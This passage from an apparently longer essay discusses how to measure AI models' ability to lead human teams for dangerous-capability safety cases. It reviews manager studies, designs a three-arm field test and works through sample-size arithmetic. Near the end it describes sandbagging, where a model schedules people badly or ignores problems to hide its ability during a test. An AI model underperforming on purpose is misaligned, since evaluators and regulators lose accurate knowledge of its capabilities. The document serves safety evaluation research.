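- γ_M and γ_W are weights, estimated from all the groups, for how much each of those skills matters.
- ε is the surplus, the part of the result that the skills do not predict. It is negative if the group did worse than expected.

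A manager's estimated contribution is the average surplus of the *n* groups that the manager led:

a = (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_n) / n

Suppose one manager's four groups had predicted scores of 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.5, and actual scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1. The surpluses are 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so the manager's contribution is their average, about 0.28. Two groups scored close to or below average, but all four did better than predicted from their members' skills.

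Four groups are too few to judge any one manager. Scores vary by about one standard deviation from group to group, so an average over four has a chance error of about 1/√4 = 0.5 standard deviations. Weidmann and colleagues therefore estimated how much managers differ overall, using a statistical model that separates lasting differences between managers from luck. After adjusting for skills, they found that a manager one standard deviation better than average raised a group's score by 0.22 standard deviations (p = 0.03). Without that adjustment the gain was 0.28, about the same as from workers who were one standard deviation more skilled.

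When the researchers used only the 90 managers they had appointed by lottery, one version of the estimate fell to 0.18 and was no longer statistically significant. But evidence from outside the laboratory points the same way. Among 73 managers whose careers the researchers could follow on LinkedIn, those who scored one standard deviation higher had 0.16 more promotions a year; the average was 0.25. At a South American grocery chain, a store manager who was one standard deviation better raised sales by about 25%, although the chain had not assigned its managers at random.

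The experiment also provides some evidence on whether tests of separate abilities can predict leadership. In the lottery group, the best predictors were a test of allocating resources and a test of abstract reasoning, with correlations of only 0.23 and 0.22. Noise in the four-group averages lowers these figures, and a rough correction would raise them to about 0.5. At least among people, individual tests partly predict who will lead well but leave much of the difference between leaders unexplained.

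Being a good teammate may also take different abilities from being a good manager. In *Team Players*, the people who improved their groups' performance were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes but no better at abstract reasoning. Among the lottery managers, the better ones were stronger at abstract reasoning but no better at reading emotions. The two experiments used different tasks and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat a model's score on a teamwork benchmark as a measure of leadership.

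### Human leaders with AI followers

Bringing groups of people together at the same time is expensive. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested whether AI followers could replace human ones. They had 249 people each lead six groups of human followers and six groups of GPT-4o followers. The groups solved puzzles, such as finding the fault in a machine, using clues divided among their members. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to draw out the clues, combine them and say how likely each answer was.

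In this task, leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below. People who did well with human followers also tended to do well with AI followers, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.52 after the researchers controlled for the leaders' own typing speed, puzzle-solving skill and reasoning ability.

Chance errors in both tests make these correlations look weaker than they are. The standard correction is

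corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning the share of the variation in scores that is not due to chance. The corrected correlations were 0.81 and 0.69. The AI version cost $23 per participant and ran by itself, while the human version cost $114 and needed two researchers to supervise it.

The same shortcut may not work for AI leaders. All the leaders in this experiment were people, and the human followers might respond quite differently to direction from a machine. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers said that AI systems used for management were presumed correct, which made compliance the default and deviation difficult. That might help an AI leader get its instructions followed, but it could also make people less likely to point out mistakes the way the baristas did when the AI manager of the Stockholm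 café ordered eggs.

Abilities that go together in people can also occur separately in AI models. A person who is good at questioning AI followers is probably good at questioning people too, because they learned both from a lifetime of conversation. But training a model on thousands of hours of work with other AI agents might make it much better at leading agents without making it any better at leading people. Weidmann, Xu and Deming found one sign of such a gap even among human leaders: a positive tone was associated with success in human groups, but much less so with AI followers. A cold but efficient model might therefore score well in simulation but lose the human members of its team.

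A correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. If AI followers raised every AI leader's score by the same amount, the two tests would rank the models identically, but the simulation would still overrate all of them. An inability argument depends on the level of the scores because it requires evidence that a model falls below some limit.

Researchers could check by having AI models lead both kinds of group, but they would need many models. With only ten, an observed correlation of 0.69 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.92.

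### What short experiments with AI facilitators found

Two experiments have put a language model into live groups of people and compared those groups with others that had no model. Each group had to choose the best of several options, with the relevant facts divided among its members. In both experiments, the model could guide the discussion but had no authority over anyone.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with human facilitators. They assigned 281 groups of five to one of four conditions: no facilitator, a single message encouraging members to share what they knew, an untrained human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator, but they did not make better decisions. The best option won in 31% of groups without a facilitator,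 21% with the message, 30% with a human and 23% with GPT-4o. The differences were not statistically significant.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with GPT-5. The model summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement, with the timing based on the conversation. With this help, 56.5% of groups agreed on the best of three job candidates, compared with 32.6% without it. The model was not told which candidate was best, so it improved the decision without supplying expertise.

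Chance alone probably doesn't explain the different outcomes. Alsobay and colleagues' percentages imply a 95% confidence interval from about 23 percentage points worse with GPT-4o to 6 points better, which excludes a gain of 24 points. The newer model and the better-timed messages may have helped. The task was also easier in one respect, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate. In the earlier experiment, everyone's information favored the same wrong city, so the members started out agreeing on it.

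These experiments show that a model can improve how a group shares information and reaches agreement, at least in a short conversation. Nobody had to divide up weeks of work, replace someone who left or keep a promise from the week before. Córdova and colleagues did not include a human facilitator, so their result cannot show whether a person would have helped as much.

### A harmless test with three arms

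A fuller test could use something like a neighborhood repair fair, where volunteers mend residents' broken belongings. Each team would have four weeks to prepare and five paid members: a bicycle mechanic, someone who mends clothes, someone who repairs small appliances, a publicist, and someone to find a venue and get permission. The score would be the number of items that still worked a week after the fair, counted by inspectors who did not know how the team had been led.

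Researchers would assign teams at random, within each town, to one of three arms:

1. Teams with no leader get the goal, a budget, a group chat and automatic reminders of the deadlines.
2. Teams with a human leader get the same things, plus a person who can assign work, spend the budget and call on a list of replacements.
3. Teams with an AI leader get the same things, plus a model with exactly the same powers as the human leader.

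The reminders keep the AI leader from being credited with effects that a calendar could produce. Both kinds of leader would communicate only by text and phone, so that the comparison reflects their decisions more than their physical presence. The human leaders should not simply be the people who most want the job, because those people may lead less well, and weak human leaders would make the AI look better than it is. In the experiment with managers, teams led by the people who most wanted the job did 0.13 standard deviations worse than teams whose leaders were chosen by lottery, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

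The leader should also lack the members' expertise, because otherwise the test would mix leadership with technical help. Researchers could choose human leaders who cannot repair bicycles, but they cannot remove a model's knowledge of them. They could instead give every team, in all three arms, the same AI assistant for technical questions, so that differences between teams would come mainly from how the leader organized the work.

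Participants might also use AI themselves. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on eight tasks that economists commonly use to measure people's effort, and found that models could solve most of them accurately at negligible cost. This is one reason to choose a physical task such as repairing a bicycle, which a chatbot can't do for the participants. But a team without a leader could still ask a chatbot for a plan, and a human leader could pass on a chatbot's decisions. Researchers could ask people to record such use, though some would not. Hidden AI help in the first two arms would make the AI leader's contribution look smaller than it is.

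Planned setbacks would test whether a leader can keep a plan going. For example, every team might lose its venue in the second week, lose a member in the third, and receive a delivery with the wrong parts. The researchers would record how long each team took to notice and fix each problem. This could be the most informative part of the test, since Weidmann and colleagues found that good managers made about half as many monitoring errors as others, and that monitoring and motivation mattered more than matching workers to tasks.

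Participants would have to agree to all this beforehand, knowing that an AI might lead them, that the researchers would stage some of the setbacks, and that they could leave at any time and keep their pay for the work already done. Letting people leave freely is ethical and also improves the measurement, because staying is weak evidence of good leadership if people lose money by leaving, as the employees of the AI-run shops would have.

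How the AI presents itself could also affect the result. Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, told 556 people in teams of three that a human or an AI manager would give a small award to the best player, but the award was random. People who got it rated their manager as more trustworthy and competent, and those who missed out were especially negative about AI managers presented as female. The experiment measured only opinions of the managers, who didn't actually manage the teams, but it shows why the AI leader should have the same neutral name and voice in every team.

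### How many teams the test would need

The number of teams depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to be able to detect. For a comparison between two arms, the number needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that does not exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists. For d = 0.3, the formula gives about 175 teams per arm. A leader with that effect would move an average team from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

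| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | Teams per arm | Team members in three arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 945 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 2,625 |
| 0.22 (a good manager compared with an average one) | 325 | 4,875 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 23,550 |

If each member worked five hours a week for four weeks at $20 an hour, paying the 2,625 people needed to detect a difference of 0.3 would cost $1.05 million. Paying 175 human leaders at the same rate would add $70,000, and venues, parts and research staff would add further costs. The total would be high for an academic experiment but not for a company that trains leading AI models.

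In the experiment with managers, the members' skills explained about a tenth of the variation between groups, so measuring those skills beforehand would cut the 175 teams needed to roughly 157. The experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, with 70 groups per arm, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.47 standard deviations or more, so a similar study of leadership could easily miss a useful leader's effect.

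Researchers could measure how well one AI model leads far more precisely than they could for any individual person. A person can lead only a few groups, so any estimate of that person's contribution is very uncertain. The same model can lead all 175 teams in its arm at once, which cuts the chance error in its average score from 0.5 to about 0.08.

The design leaves out the case where a model advises a human leader whom the group already trusts. That comparison may be the most important one for safety, but testing it would require a fourth arm with another 175 teams.

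### Why showing inability takes more

Finding that a model raises teams' average results is enough to show that it can lead in that setting, but a study with too few teams could miss a real effect. With 175 teams per arm, an observed difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the model could still improve on having no leader by nearly as much as a good manager improves on an average one. If the model had no effect, researchers would need about 1,240 teams per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit of 0.1 standard deviations or more.

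An average can also hide rare successes. If a model rescued one hopeless team in 50 and did nothing for the others, the average would barely move, but a developer worried about rare catastrophes would care about that one team.

Researchers could look for rare successes directly by choosing a task so hard to organize that teams without a leader almost never complete it, then counting how often teams with an AI leader succeed. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.05 and n = 59, this is 0.048, so 59 failures in a row support the claim that the success rate is below 5%, with 95% confidence. If one team succeeded, supporting the same claim would require 93 trials.

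But a 5% success rate could still be dangerous. If 20 groups each had that chance, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would succeed. Meeting the threshold proposed for manipulation tests, below 0.1% with 99% confidence, takes about 4,600 trials without a success. With teams of five at the wages assumed above, testing a single task would require 23,000 people and $9.2 million.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the ways people would use the model. If all 59 teams got the same badly written instructions for their AI leader, they might fail because of the instructions rather than the model's limits. Evaluators would have to try several kinds of scaffolding, then test the best one. They would also have to work fast, because a developer may replace the model before a months-long test is finished.

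### Could the results mislead?

Organizing a repair fair with a lawful group is very different from leading a secret group that plans to cause harm, but it may be a reasonable proxy task. Secrecy makes a leader's job harder, so a model that cannot lead a lawful group seems unlikely to be able to lead a secret one.

This reasoning fails if secrecy also makes part of the job easier. People who share a strong belief may put up with bad management that would drive away paid strangers, so a model might lose half its repair team to boredom and still hold a devoted group together. Researchers could partly test this by recruiting groups that already care about a shared goal, such as amateur choirs or local charities, and by varying how much the members may talk to one another. Neither change would reproduce the fear of arrest, so a safety case could not treat success or failure at the fair as a direct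 measure of how the model would perform in the dangerous situation.

Four weeks may also be too short to test loyalty. Suppose 3% of members leave each week under an ordinary leader and 1.5% under a good one. After four weeks, 89% and 94% of members remain, a difference that a small test could easily miss. After a year, 21% and 46% remain. Longer tests would help, but researchers can also learn more from short ones by counting every departure instead of discarding teams that fall apart. Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 groups, about a quarter of the total, mostly because somebody did not cast a final vote. That is reasonable in a study of short discussions, but whether members stay is one of the main results of a leadership test.

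Sandbagging is harder to deal with, because a model that wanted to hide its ability could schedule people badly or ignore a problem, and these failures would look like ordinary mistakes. Training a model on good examples can sometimes bring out a hidden ability, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this doesn't work for abilities people have no examples of. Developers have plenty of correct answers to biology questions, but few complete records of an AI leading people well for months. A model might be less likely to recognize a test at a real fair with real members than in a simulated shop, though a run of staged setbacks could reveal the test. Sandbagging would not cast doubt on a good result, however, because a model cannot fake an improvement in its teams.

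An AI may lead simulated followers better or worse than it would lead people, but evaluators could still use simulations to compare hundreds of prompts and tools cheaply before trying the most promising setup with human teams. A developer should not base a claim of inability on simulated teams alone until AI leaders have been tested with both simulated and human teams.

### What a safety case can do in the meantime

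Developers can acknowledge that an AI's leadership ability is untested even before a test for it exists. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts. Three of the assumptions apply to current models: that evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm, that a model that fails a proxy task could not do the dangerous task it stands in for, and that evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

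For a biology test, the declared assumption might read: "We assume that this model's help with planning and organizing could not make the difference between failure and success for a group that already has trained scientists." Reviewers could then ask for evidence, and readers would know that the test scores do not provide any. At present, readers have to notice the omission themselves.

A declared assumption may still be false. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if a developer could not justify its assumptions, and they concede that many cannot currently be justified. If their rule were applied strictly to leadership, it could stop the development of almost any capable model. A developer would then have a strong reason to leave the assumption about leadership off its list, so outside reviewers should be able to add missing assumptions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in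 Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly demands that developers support each claim, rely on it only as far as the evidence allows, and give others an effective way to challenge it. It also warns that filling in a checklist cannot establish that a measurement supports a claim.

A developer could avoid the measurement problem by assuming that the model leads as well as a skilled human manager, and then arguing that other limits would still prevent the harm. For example, a group may lack materials, equipment or practical laboratory skill. The history of state weapons programs suggests that good management alone does not supply these.

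If the developer assumes that the model can organize any group successfully, the safety argument depends much more on the other limits. Suppose recruiting a group and carrying out the work each have a 1% chance of success. The overall chance is then 0.01 × 1 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Even with only one attempt a year, that is a thousand times the yearly limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. The developer would need strong evidence that the chance of successful recruitment or execution is much lower than 1%, or would have to add safeguards and stop calling the argument one of inability.

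A skilled human manager may also be too low a standard, because a model can talk to every member at once and work around the clock. A cautious developer could assume that the model leads even better than such a manager. If the safety case still holds under that assumption, the developer doesn't need to know how well the model leads. Otherwise, the developer has a specific reason to run the test.
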